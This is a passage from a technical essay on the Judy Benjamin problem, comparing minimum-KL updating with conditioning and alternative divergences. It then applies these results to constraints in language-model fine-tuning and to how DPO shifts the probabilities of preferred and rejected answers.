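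Minimum-KL updating agrees with conditioning whenever an outcome becomes certain given A. If the outcome's old probability given A was p, then D is ln(1/p), and the update multiplies the odds of A by exp(−D), which is p. Conditioning on "A is false or the outcome occurs" also multiplies them by p. Any rule that agrees with conditioning in this case and varies continuously with the officer's figure must therefore raise the probability of Blue above 1/2 when that figure is close enough to 1. Van Fraassen wrote that this might be the beginning of the further justification he had asked for.

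Continuity doesn't determine the size of the shift at 3/4, or even its direction, since a rule could leave Blue at 1/2 for moderate values and still rise to 2/3 as the value approaches 1.

A counting argument gives some support to the exact size of the shift. Suppose many soldiers are dropped independently with the same chances as Judy, and a report says that exactly three quarters of those in Red territory are in the Headquarters area. Such a split is more likely by chance when few soldiers are in Red. With 4 of them there, the probability of a three-to-one split is 25%, and with 40 it is less than 0.1%. For large numbers, each extra soldier in Red multiplies the probability by roughly exp(−D). Conditioning on the report therefore makes it almost certain that about 53.3% of the soldiers are in Blue. Under these assumptions, minimum-KL updating approximates ordinary conditioning on a frequency.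 The assumptions don't fit Judy's own case, however, because she is one soldier and the officer's 3/4 is a better-informed person's opinion about where she is.

Another defence, in Vasudevan's *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020), interprets Judy's answer as "epistemic charity", meaning that she assumes the officer's report leaves out no relevant information. This replaces the usual explanation of MaxEnt, that she is trying to be as uncertain as the evidence allows. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, replies with an example that favours leaving the probability of Red unchanged, and proposes a different account of what the rule assumes. If the shift depends on an assumption about the informant, the figure of 3/4 alone can't justify it for every informant.

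Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, linked Williams's limiting case to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Sleeping Beauty is woken on Monday if a coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. A drug erases her memory in between, so she doesn't know what day it is when she wakes. The coin and the day have four possible combinations, and being awake rules out heads on Tuesday, much as the officer rules out one quarter of Judy's map. Bovens argued that the two cases should have the same solution, with probability 1/3 for heads and for Red. He withdrew the argument later that year. Bovens and Ferreira (2010), in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, traced the mistake to ignoring the other messages that Judy might have received. The probability of Blue is still 2/3 if Judy learns only that she isn't in Red Second Company,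 but the analogy gives no independent reason to believe this.

### Other measures of distance

In 1986 van Fraassen, R. I. G. Hughes and Gilbert Harman returned to the problem. According to *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019), the three used the limiting case to argue that Judy's probability of Red need not stay the same. They also raised a deeper difficulty by presenting two other measures of distance that reproduce Jeffrey's rule and seem just as conservative, but give Judy different answers.

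Eva and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such measures. An f-divergence takes the ratio of new to old probability for each possibility, applies a convex function to it, and averages the result under the old distribution. Minimising any of the standard ones gives Jeffrey's rule when the constraint assigns new probabilities to the cells of a partition. They disagree when the constraint is a conditional probability. Eva and colleagues' formulas give these results for Judy:

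| Quantity minimised | Factor applied to the odds of Red | Blue at 3/4 | Blue as the figure approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(posterior\|\|prior), the usual rule | 0.877 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.933 | 0.517 | 0.667 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.800 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| D(prior\|\|posterior) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The Hellinger distance adds up squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The chi-squared divergence adds up squared differences between the probabilities, each divided by the old probability. Both satisfy Williams's limiting case, so that case is no reason to prefer the usual rule to them. Shore and Johnson's consistency requirements give those who accept them a reason to choose the usual rule, though what the requirements establish is disputed.

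The last row is the measure that Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, use to underpin their answer. They keep the requirement that Red stay at 1/2, and they reverse the order of the two distributions. With the prior first, the divergence is

D(P||Q) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] + aD* + (1 − a)D₀*,

where D* and D₀* are the conditional divergences with their arguments also reversed. The constraint fixes aD*, D₀* can be zero, and the remaining two terms are smallest when b = a, so the probability of A doesn't change.

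The proof depends on D* being weighted by a, the old probability, which is fixed. In the usual rule the weight is b, the new probability, so lowering b reduces the changed conditional distribution's contribution to the divergence. Douven and Romeijn replace the I-projection with an M-projection onto the set of distributions that meet the constraint.

Douven and Romeijn also reach the answer without any measure of distance, by applying Jeffrey's rule with probabilities of 3/8 for Red Headquarters, 1/8 for Red Second Company and 1/2 for Blue. Van Fraassen's example had seemed to require more than Jeffrey's rule, but they argue that it doesn't. Their version, which they take from the philosopher Richard Bradley, is called Adams conditioning. It changes the probabilities given A and keeps the probability of A the same.

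Jeffrey's rule can't produce the 1/2 for Blue, because that figure is part of the input. Critics have accused Douven and Romeijn of begging the question, and they reply that they are reporting an intuition about the case, not making an argument. Eva and colleagues prove that if Judy treats "Red stays at 1/2" as a second constraint, minimising any f-divergence gives the same answer as Douven and Romeijn's. The officer said he didn't know whether she was in Red territory, and she might take that as a reason to leave its probability alone. In this example, then, adding a constraint has the same effect as changing the measure of distance.

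### How firmly Judy holds her beliefs

Some conditional information should change the probability of its condition. Douven and Romeijn describe a jeweller who has been shot and robbed. Kate thinks Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate becomes more confident that Henry isn't the robber, and her opinion of whether he shot the jeweller stays the same. Adams conditioning would wrongly keep her probability that Henry is the robber fixed.

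For such cases Douven and Romeijn use a Hellinger distance with a weight for each possibility. A larger weight means that changing that possibility's probability adds more to the distance, so a large weight represents a firmly held belief. Their example uses the same map but changes the prior to 0.70 for Red Headquarters and 0.10 for each of the other three areas, so Red starts at 0.80. The message is that, given Red, the Second Company area is three times as probable as the Headquarters area.

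With equal weights, the probability of Red falls to 0.71. If the two Second Company areas have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1, it falls to 0.28. If the Second Company weights are raised to 100, it falls to 0.13, because the low probabilities of both Second Company areas hardly change and almost all the remaining probability must go to Blue Headquarters. Minimising D(posterior||prior) instead gives 0.59, and minimising D(prior||posterior) leaves Red at 0.80.

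The weights let one formula cover both Judy and Kate, but make it much less informative. Almost any probability for Red could be right, depending on how firmly someone holds each belief. Douven and Romeijn have no rule for setting the weights, and suggest that choosing them may be a skill, like judging the colour of a cloth by candlelight when applying Jeffrey's rule.

### Is a conditional the same as a ruled-out possibility?

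Williams's limiting case is the hardest test for the reversed divergence. If the new distribution gives Red Second Company a probability of zero, D(prior||posterior) is infinite whatever probability Blue has, so strictly the rule selects no distribution. For every figure below 1, the rule keeps Blue at 1/2. The natural extension is therefore 1/2 at 1 as well, which conflicts with the 2/3 from conditioning.

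Douven and Romeijn reply that learning "if you are in Red territory, you are in the Headquarters area" isn't the same as learning "you are not in the Red Second Company area". They illustrate the difference with two sisters, Sarah and Marian, who plan to have drinks at a hotel at sunset. It might rain, but Sarah thinks they could sit inside. Marian learns from the hotel that a wedding party will take over the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have their drinks.

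Suppose Sarah thinks the probability of rain is 0.30 and the probability of having drinks if it rains is 0.90. Ruling out "rain and drinks" by conditioning removes 0.27 of the total probability and leaves 0.03 for rain, which becomes 0.04 after rescaling. A wedding booking would wrongly make Sarah almost sure of good weather. Minimum-KL updating gives the same wrong result if the only constraint is that the probability of drinks given rain is zero.

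Eva and colleagues agree that the probability of rain should stay at 0.30, but they argue that the description of what Sarah learned is incomplete. She also learned that something will stop them from sitting inside if it rains, and she considers this independent of the weather. Conditioning on it doesn't change the probability of rain. It also guarantees that rain would prevent the drinks, so the conditional rules out nothing further. This account of the hotel example is convincing, but it depends on knowing why Marian said what she did, and Judy doesn't know how the officer arrived at his figure.

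McNamara offers a way to treat the conditional as a proposition in its own right. The four quarters of the map can be listed in 24 orders, all equally probable. The first place on a list is where Judy actually is. "If Red, then Headquarters" is true on a list when Red Headquarters comes before Red Second Company. This holds for 12 of the 24 lists, including 6 of the 12 that begin with a Blue area.

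To raise the conditional's probability from 1/2 to 3/4, Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of each list where the conditional is true by 1.5, and of each list where it is false by 0.5. The probability of the lists that begin in Blue is split evenly between these two groups, so Blue stays at 1/2. Red Headquarters rises to 3/8. McNamara proves that this procedure always matches Adams conditioning. If Judy becomes certain of the conditional, ordinary conditioning on the lists still gives 1/2 for Blue, so Blue's probability does not jump when the conditional's probability reaches 1.

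Jeffrey's rule is a case of minimum-KL updating, so minimising D(posterior||prior) gives 1/2 over the 24 lists and 0.533 over the four quarters. Hunter's treatment of the lamp worked in the same way, and in both cases the independence was present from the start. McNamara builds in this independence by assigning the lists the probabilities they would have if the quarters were drawn from an urn without replacement.

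McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, objects that such distinctions between sentences cannot defend the answer of 1/2. Suppose the officer routinely reports the odds between the two Red areas and says whether he has ruled out Blue. He has ruled out only Red Second Company, so he reports that if Judy is in Red, she has no chance of being in its Second Company area. Douven and Romeijn would leave Blue at 1/2.

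Suppose the officer had instead routinely reported the odds between Red Second Company and Blue, and mentioned whether he had ruled out Red Headquarters. On the same evidence, he would have told Judy that if she isn't in Red Headquarters, she has no chance of being in Red Second Company. By the same reasoning, the probability of Red Headquarters would stay at 1/4 and that of Blue would rise to 3/4. The officer would send either message in the same circumstances, yet Judy's probability for Blue would depend on which area he named in the "if" clause. Conditioning on her not being in Red Second Company gives Blue a probability of 2/3 in both cases.

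### An argument from accuracy

Eva and colleagues look for a reason to prefer one measure without relying on intuitions about Judy. They ask which new probabilities her old ones should lead her to expect to be most accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability one gave to what turned out to be true. If Judy's old probabilities are P, the extra inaccuracy she expects from adopting Q instead of keeping P is the average, under P, of ln[P(x)/Q(x)]. This is D(P||Q), the divergence that Douven and Romeijn minimise.

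Other scores lead to other measures. Squared error gives ordinary squared distance, but updating by it conflicts with Jeffrey's rule and has some bizarre consequences. In one published example, a person glimpses a car that doesn't look red and goes from disbelieving in ghosts to being undecided about them. Eva and colleagues cite theorems showing that D(P||Q) is the only f-divergence that can come from a score by which everyone expects their own probabilities to do best.

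An earlier version of the paper had a problem with the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. McCutcheon (2019), in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization*, criticised a proof copy that attempted to justify the usual rule. In the final version, Eva, Hartmann and Rad thank him for correcting an error and support the reversed divergence. The correction moves the recommended probability of Blue from 0.533 back to 1/2.

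Wroński (2018), in *In Good Form*, also favours the reversed divergence. He suggests that justifying a change of belief may require different methods from justifying beliefs at a single time, and elsewhere in the book he strengthens arguments for measuring accuracy by squared error. Eva and colleagues want to use a single score for both kinds of justification, and they count their result as evidence for the logarithmic score. Their argument also makes the natural but optional choice to have Judy rate every candidate by her old probabilities, including the one the officer has just corrected.

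Eva and colleagues' treatment of certainty is harder to accept. They recommend ordinary conditioning when the figure is exactly 1, and they say that the reversed divergence gives the same result. But the divergence is infinite in that case, and for every figure below 1, minimizing it leaves Judy's probability for Blue at 1/2. Her probability would therefore be 0.500 at a figure of 0.999999 and 0.667 at 1. They defend the difference on the grounds that only certainty eliminates a possibility, but Williams's continuity argument counts against this kind of jump.

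They also accept that the condition's probability should sometimes change. In their example, a scientist named Lena learns that one of her hypotheses makes an experimental result much more likely than she had thought. If she already expects the result, she should become more confident in the hypothesis. If she expects the opposite, she should become less confident, and if she has no view, her confidence should stay the same. The usual rule fails badly in the first case. If the hypothesis has probability 0.20 and the probability of the result given the hypothesis rises from 0.10 to 0.90, the exp(−D) law lowers the hypothesis's probability to 0.04, however strongly Lena expects the result.

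The reversed divergence leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 0.20 in all three situations. Eva and colleagues therefore have Lena first decide from her other beliefs whether that probability should rise, fall or stay the same. She adds that decision as a constraint and then minimises D(prior||posterior). A constraint that only gives the direction of a change doesn't determine its size. If the only extra requirement is that the probability exceed 0.20, the divergence keeps shrinking as the probability approaches 0.20 from above, so no allowed value minimises it.

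### What Judy could have predicted

McCutcheon raises a different objection to the usual rule and credits an early form of it to the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose Judy knows in advance that the officer will tell her the odds between the two Red areas. If he says they are equal, minimum-KL updating leaves her probability of Blue at 1/2, and any other odds raise it. She can therefore foresee that this probability will probably rise and cannot fall. But if she trusts the officer, her present probability of Blue should equal her expected probability after hearing from him, so it should already have been above 1/2.

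Some other message might lower the probability of Blue and offset the increase. McCutcheon considers an officer who always says so when he has ruled out Blue, which makes his silence about Blue informative. He argues that the usual rule still fails, on the plausible assumption that when Judy is in neither of two areas, evidence is less likely to rule out the larger one.

He simulated the officer's changing opinions as a poker game to see what a reasonable answer might look like. Four players, one for each quarter of the map, started with $250 each and played for small random stakes. Each player's share of the money represented the officer's probability for that quarter. When the Headquarters player held three quarters of the Red money, the average Blue share was about 0.527 in games of up to 75,000 hands and 0.492 in games of up to 250,000. When one Red player had lost everything, the average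 Blue shares were 0.664 and 0.653, respectively.

The answer thus depends on how much evidence Judy expects the officer to have, and it can be above or below 1/2. McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical solution. Grove and Halpern (1997) had obtained the intuitive 1/2 in *Probability Update* by conditioning on a model of the officer's message, but McCutcheon considers their assumptions about the officer's opinions unrealistic.

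### When a model controls the condition

Most of these objections concern what Judy has learned and from whom, so they don't apply to a developer's constraint on a language model. But the arithmetic still applies, so minimum-KL updating makes the condition rarer if the model, rather than the user's prompt, determines whether it occurs.

For example, a model that answers questions about medicines might recommend a dose in half of its answers and include a safety warning in 20% of those. The developer wants warnings in 80% of the answers that recommend a dose. The conditional divergence D is 0.83 nats, so the minimum-KL update multiplies the odds of recommending a dose by 0.435, and the share of answers that recommend one falls from 50% to 30%. The counting argument fits this case better than it fits Judy's, because the 80% is an actual frequency across many answers.

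KL-regularised reinforcement learning would have the same optimum if the developer gave 0.2 points for a dose with a warning, −0.8 for a dose without one and 0 for no dose, with β at about 0.36. The zero for answers without a dose is essential. If the developer instead gave one point for a dose with a warning and 0 for any other answer, at the same β, 80% of doses would again come with a warning. But the model would recommend a dose in 80% of its answers instead of 30%, at a divergence of 0.86 nats instead of 0.33. The exp(−D) law therefore applies when the model meets the requirement with the smallest possible divergence. A reward that meets it in another way can raise the probability of the condition, here recommending a dose, instead of lowering it.

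The developer can also prevent the shift in two ways. One is to keep the 80% requirement but measure distance as D(reference||model), which, by Douven and Romeijn's result, would leave the share of answers that recommend a dose at 50%. The other is to keep the usual divergence and add a requirement that half of all answers recommend a dose, which raises the minimum divergence from 0.33 nats to 0.42.

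## When minimum-KL updating disagrees with conditioning on the message

The officer could have said something else to Judy, so his message is an event she can condition on. To do this, she needs probabilities for what he would say in each situation, but no special rule for conditional probabilities. Comparing the result with the minimum-KL answer tests minimum-KL updating more strictly than checking it against intuitions about Blue territory.

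### Monty Hall and the choice of message

A contestant on a game show picks door 1 of three. One door hides a car, with equal probability for each door, and the other two hide goats. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens door 3, reveals a goat, and lets the contestant switch to door 2. Conditioning on "the car isn't behind door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each, so switching seems to offer no advantage.

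That calculation leaves out how Monty chose the door. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and he opens door 3 with some probability h. Given that he opened door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is therefore h/(1 + h). If he chooses at random, h is 1/2, so this probability is 1/3 and switching doubles the chance of winning.

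In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) call the set of three car positions the naive space and the set of possible pairs of a position and a message the sophisticated space. For a given message, conditioning gives the same answer in both spaces exactly when the message is equally probable in every state where it is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because the message describes the true state coarsely and the chance of receiving it doesn't depend on the details it leaves out.

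In the puzzle, the condition holds for door 3 only if h is 1. But then Monty opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so a contestant who sees door 2 open should be certain of winning by switching, whereas naive conditioning gives 1/2. So no value of h makes naive conditioning right for both doors. It would be right if Monty didn't know where the car was, tossed a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3, and happened to reveal a goat.

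Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition always holds when no two possible messages can be true in the same state. If there are exactly two possible messages and they overlap, the condition can't hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. Jeffrey's rule needs a similar condition within each cell. In the example of the cloth seen by candlelight, the viewer's glimpse must be equally probable whether or not a green cloth will sell tomorrow, and likewise for the other colours.

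### Why Judy's posteriors don't average to her prior

McCutcheon's objection was that, if Judy knows the officer will report q, the probability of the Headquarters area given Red, she can foresee that any value except 1/2 will raise her probability for Blue. If minimum-KL updating also agrees with conditioning on his report, the law of total probability requires

1/2 = Σ P(he reports q) × P(Blue | he reports q).

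An average of numbers that are all at least 1/2 can equal 1/2 only if every number above 1/2 has zero weight. Judy must therefore have been certain that he would report 1/2, so she learns nothing new from that report. If she had instead given equal chances to reports of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, her expected probability for Blue after the message would be 0.522, compared with her present probability of 0.500.

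The conflict comes from the whole set of possible messages. For the figure of 3/4 alone, conditioning would give the same answer as hers if, compared with Red Second Company, the officer's words were three times as probable in Red Headquarters and 2.28 times as probable in Blue. *Superconditioning* (2024) similarly represents a shift from a prior to new probabilities as conditioning in a finer-grained space. A finite set of possible posteriors fits into one such space if their average, under some positive weights, equals the prior.

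An officer who sometimes talks about Blue can meet that requirement. Suppose he chooses among four messages that Judy considers equally probable: the Headquarters area has probability 3/4 given Red, 1/4 given Red, 3/4 given Blue, or 1/4 given Blue. The messages about Red raise the probability of Blue to 0.533, and the messages about Blue lower it to 0.467. Averaged over the four messages, each quarter of the map has probability exactly 1/4, so minimum-KL updating can be the correct response to all of them. But the officer would need an odd habit of slightly favouring the half where Judy isn't, talking about Red 53.3% of the time when she is in Blue and 46.7% of the time when she is in Red. Nothing in van Fraassen's story suggests such a habit.

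### The original theorem

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published the objection in 1971 as a criticism of Jaynes. *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (Friedman, 1973) restates it for a physical system with n possible energies. Under MaxEnt, someone who knows only the list of energies gives each a probability of 1/n, then applies an exponential tilt on learning the system's expected energy. Friedman and Shimony proved that these two steps are consistent with conditioning only if the person was already certain that the expected energy would equal the plain average of the list. Physically, this means being certain that the surroundings are infinitely hot.

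With energies of 1, 2 and 3, the tilted probability of the middle one is

1 / (1 + exp(λ) + exp(−λ)).

The two exponentials add up to at least 2, so this probability is at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when λ is zero. Any informative report therefore makes the middle energy less probable, much as any informative report from the officer makes Red less probable.

The 1971 proof assumed that one of the possible energies equals the average. An ordinary die has no face showing 3.5, so the proof didn't cover it. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed the assumption for any quantity with at least three distinct values. If the rule agrees with conditioning, then averaging over the values of λ that the report might lead to must give

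average of [exp(λEⱼ) / Σ exp(λEₖ)] = 1/n

for every energy Eⱼ. Now replace Eⱼ in the numerator with a number that can vary continuously. The left side becomes a strictly convex function of that number, unless λ is certain to be zero. A strictly convex function can't take the same value at three different points, which proves the result. The same steps work with an unequal prior, because each prior probability appears on both sides and cancels. With only two values the proof fails, as it should, since the rule is then Jeffrey's rule with two cells and the possible posteriors can average to the prior.

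The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld strengthened the objection in 1986 with a result about minimum-KL updating on a new conditional probability, the kind of information Judy receives. Grünwald and Halpern report that, under very weak conditions, no larger space makes the rule agree with conditioning on messages of this form.

### Two constraints that overlap

The conflict can arise even without conditional probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern consider messages that give new probabilities to two events, where either event can happen with or without the other. They prove that if two such messages each have a positive probability of being sent, minimum-KL updating can match conditioning for both only if both are "Jeffrey-like". A message is Jeffrey-like if updating on one of its two probabilities already makes the other correct, so Jeffrey's rule would be enough. If we plot every possible pair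 of probabilities as a point in a square, the Jeffrey-like pairs have no area.

Suppose rain and strong wind are independent and each has a probability of 1/2, so they occur together on 25% of days. A forecaster accurately gives each a 70% chance on half of all days and a 30% chance on the other half. Minimum-KL updating keeps rain and wind independent, so it gives a 49% probability of their occurring together after the high forecast and 9% after the low one. These average 29%, whereas the probabilities from conditioning on the forecast must average 25%.

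Conditioning on the forecast would have to give figures that average 25%, such as 45% and 5%. The exact pair depends on how the forecaster's information relates to the combination of rain and wind. The forecast doesn't include that relationship, and minimum-KL updating assumes independence in its place.

Grünwald and Halpern say that minimum-KL updating does well when the constraint is the observed average of a large sample, because its answer is then close to the one from conditioning, as it was in the counting argument with many soldiers. Many successful applications are of this kind. Elsewhere, they suggest that ignoring the extra information often does better than any of the naive rules, but leave that idea for future work.

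### A model of the officer's opinions

Grove and Halpern construct a larger space for Judy in which conditioning leaves her probability of Blue at 1/2. They interpret the message as a true statement about the officer's beliefs. His beliefs are a probability distribution over the four quarters, and before the call Judy considers every such distribution equally likely. He always reports his probability for the Headquarters area given Red, slightly rounded. She trusts him, so her probability for any area is the average of the probabilities he might have.

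Under these assumptions, the officer's probability for Blue is independent of how he divides his probability for Red between its two areas. Judy learns only that division from the message, so her expectation of his probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever figure he reports.

Grove and Halpern acknowledge that "equally likely" has no unique meaning for a continuous range of opinions, and that Judy might expect other kinds of message. McCutcheon's doubts about these assumptions are reasonable, but the model shows that a coherent believer can have the popular intuition. Seidenfeld's theorem makes it hard to find such a model for the minimum-KL answer, 0.533.

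The model also clarifies Williams's limiting case, in which the figure is 1. If Judy learns that the officer's probability for Red Second Company, *given Red*, is below some tiny number, her probability for Blue stays at 1/2. If she learns instead that his overall probability for Red Second Company is below that number, her probability for Blue rises to almost 2/3, because an officer who gives little probability to Red as a whole easily satisfies this condition. As the tiny number approaches zero, both conditions describe an officer who has ruled out Red Second Company. Grove and Halpern warn that conditioning on an event of probability zero can give different answers depending on which quantity one treats as having been measured.

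### Is a constraint something one learns?

Some early defenders of MaxEnt accepted the conclusion of the 1971 theorem but denied that it was a problem. Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, argued that "the expected value is the plain average" and "I have no reason to prefer one value to another" mean the same thing. Friedman replied that the first statement reports a discovery, while the second reports ignorance. He added that a probability that may fall but can never rise was too high to begin with. He also tried reading the constraint as a range of expected energies. MaxEnt then leaves the probabilities uniform if the range includes the plain average, and otherwise tilts them until the expected energy reaches the nearest end of the range, so the change is still one-sided.

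Arthur Hobson argued in 1972 that the supposedly absurd certainty was reasonable, because someone who knows only that a die is a cube with numbered faces should expect its long-run average to be 3.5. Shimony answers that the die's centre of mass might be slightly off-centre, which would change the average. Being certain of 3.5 means giving zero probability to a large region of possible positions, which is strange for a principle meant to acknowledge ignorance.

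Jaynes argued more convincingly that a required average describes a probability distribution and is not an event in the space where that distribution is defined, so Bayes' theorem can't be applied to it. Williams likewise recommended minimum-KL updating for constraints that ordinary conditioning can't handle. This answers the charge that the rule contradicts the probability axioms, because the contradiction appears only when someone adds the messages to the space. But Judy hears her message over the radio and can assign probabilities in advance to what it will say, so in her case the messages can be added to the space.

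Judy could still adopt a policy of treating certain messages as instructions. Grove and Halpern point out that she already does this in van Fraassen's version of the problem, where she must make her beliefs satisfy the officer's condition. Although a policy can't be true or false, it can lose her money. Suppose she knows that the officer will say either 1/4 or 3/4. She considers 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if she is in Blue, and she sells one to a bookmaker. After either message, she values the ticket at 53.3 cents and buys it back at that price. She loses 3.3 cents whichever figure the officer gives and wherever she is.

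Philosophers call an updating rule dynamically coherent if it protects its user from this kind of guaranteed loss. Brian Skyrms, in *Updating, supposing, and maxent* (1987), concludes that MaxEnt fails this standard as a general rule for updating beliefs. He defends it instead as a way to work out how chances would change under a supposition. For example, someone might ask what the chance of each face would be if a die's average were 4.5, without having learned anything about the die. Several suppositions can all make the same outcome less probable. The resulting chances don't have to average out to the original one, because the suppositions aren't alternative pieces of news of which exactly one will arrive. Skyrms argues that the features that suit MaxEnt to supposing make it unsuitable for updating.

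The charge of incoherence is strongest when the believer can list the possible messages in advance. Grünwald and Halpern concede that Judy almost certainly had no such list before she called headquarters. Her loss to the bookmaker depends on knowing that every possible message will raise her probability for Blue. Without that knowledge, minimum-KL updating may be a usable shortcut, but the theorems don't guarantee that it approximates what a better-informed Judy would believe.

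### When the constraint is a goal

Requiring warnings in 80% of answers that recommend a dose is closer to supposing, in Skyrms's sense, than to learning from a message, as Judy does. The reference model didn't assign a probability to the requirement, and the results of the different requirements a developer could impose needn't average out to any particular distribution. A mismatch with conditioning is therefore not an error in itself. A bookmaker can't exploit it either, because the probabilities describe how often the model writes something and aren't anyone's betting odds. The comparison with Judy would be closer for a model that infers why it was given its training data, but the formula for the I-projection includes no such inference.

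The result for overlapping constraints is also no longer an objection in fine-tuning, though it is still useful as a prediction. If half of a model's answers are formal, half are short, and the two features are independent, requiring 70% of answers to be formal and 70% to be short makes 49% of them both. This figure was a guess about the world in the weather example, but in fine-tuning it describes the optimum exactly, and a developer who wants a different figure can add it as a third constraint.

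Coarsening at random still matters when developers take a target from data. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are good, and users rate 10% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 answers, users rate 80 good ones and 60 bad ones, so only 57% of the rated answers are good. A developer who treats that as the rate for all answers has assumed that ratings are missing at random, and the constraint would be wrong before any minimisation begins. Grünwald and Halpern discuss the same assumption in medical trials, where patients who drop out may have responded differently to a drug.

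The one-sided drift carries over in full. The table gives the exact projection for several requirements in the medicine example, where the reference model recommends a dose in half its answers and includes a warning in 20% of those.

| Required share of dose recommendations with a warning | Share of answers that recommend a dose |
|---|---|
| 5% | 47.7% |
| 20% (no change) | 50.0% |
| 50% | 44.4% |
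| 80% | 30.3% |
| 95% | 20.7% |

A developer who wants fewer warnings and one who wants many more both end up with fewer recommendations. If a company trained one model to the 5% requirement and another to the 80% requirement, and sent half of its users to each, the overall share of answers with a dose would be 39%. A drop like this in the average would mean that Judy's probabilities were incoherent, but for the company it is a change in what its models write, and reversing the direction of the requirement doesn't undo it.

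## Preference pairs: what happens to the probability of both answers

Requiring a model to include warnings with dose recommendations makes the recommendations rarer, because the model determines how often it recommends a dose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of fine-tuning on human preferences, imposes the same kind of requirement on every pair of answers in its training data. Minimum-KL updating would make the better answer more probable and the pair as a whole less probable. In practice, DPO often makes both answers less probable, and the answers that become more probable can be the ones the developer most wanted to avoid.

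### How DPO works

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out to replace the reward model and the reinforcement learning that follows it with a single round of supervised training. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The best model Q for a reward r is the exponential tilt of the reference model P, so r(x) = β ln [Q(x)/P(x)] + β ln Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. This leaves a loss for each pair that requires no reward model:

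L = −ln σ(β ln [Q(w)/P(w)] − β ln [Q(l)/P(l)]).

Let R be the factor by which training multiplies the odds of w against l. The loss is −ln σ(β ln R), so it depends on the model only through R. If 75% of people prefer w, the loss is lowest when R is 3 to the power 1/β, or about 59,000 when β is 0.1. If the data contain only one judgement per pair, as is common, no finite R minimizes the loss, and the odds keep growing until training stops.

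These odds are relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a hundred times the probability of the preferred one, a tenfold improvement in the odds still leaves the rejected answer ten times as probable. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proves that DPO matches reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only when the optimal RLHF model favours the answers people prefer, an assumption that often fails in practice.

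A DPO pair has the same form as Judy's message. The loss depends only on how likely the model is to give the preferred answer, given that it gives one of the two. It doesn't depend on the total probability of the two answers, which corresponds to Judy's probability of being in Red territory. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as having one equation for two unknown probabilities. In its example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 1%, and the target odds are 20 to 1, so R is 10. Every row of the table after the first meets that target, so these rows all have the same DPO loss.

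| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Total | D(model\|\|reference), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.00% | 1.00% | 3.00% | 0 |
| Minimum-KL update | 2.25% | 0.11% | 2.36% | 0.007 |
| Total held at 3% | 2.86% | 0.14% | 3.00% | 0.007 |
| Gradient descent, one free score per answer | 6.10% | 0.31% | 6.41% | 0.031 |
| Both answers rise | 40.0% | 2.00% | 42.0% | 0.914 |
| Both answers fall | 0.100% | 0.005% | 0.105% | 0.026 |

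Asadi and colleagues give the fifth row and a version of the last, in which they misstate the rejected answer's probability as 0.02%.

### What the exact projection would do

Let s be the preferred answer's share of the pair's probability before training, and q its share afterwards. By the exp(−D) law, minimum-KL updating multiplies the odds of giving either answer by exp(−D), where D is the divergence of the new shares from the old. The individual answers change by these factors:

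- preferred answer: R^(1−q) / Z
- rejected answer: R^(−q) / Z
- every other answer: 1 / Z

The pair's total probability falls, so the other answers must gain probability, which means Z is below 1. R is above 1, so the preferred answer's factor is above 1 too. The preferred answer's probability therefore always rises, and the rejected answer's probability falls by more than that rise.

The pair's total probability never falls below s times its original value, where s is the share of that total the preferred answer held before the update. This is because D rises towards ln(1/s) as q approaches 1, so exp(−D) never drops below s. If the two answers started out equally probable, their total can at most halve. In the limit where q reaches 1, the update is equivalent to conditioning on the model not giving the rejected answer.

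If a prompt has several pairs and no answer appears in more than one, the probability of every preferred answer also rises. If an answer is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, its probability may fall.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more likely. If both answers in a pair are poor compared with what else the model could write, training against a reward model that covers all answers would lower the probability of both. Asadi and colleagues observe that the best results usually come from raising the probability of some answers outside the training data. A fall in the preferred answer's probability can thus be an improvement, but the pair contains no information about which unseen answers should become more likely.

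The table also shows that good and bad outcomes can differ very little in KL divergence. A model that never gave either answer would be only 0.030 nats from the reference model. A particular hundred-token answer usually has a tiny probability, so losing it would barely change the divergence, and even an explicit KL penalty would do little to prevent that loss.

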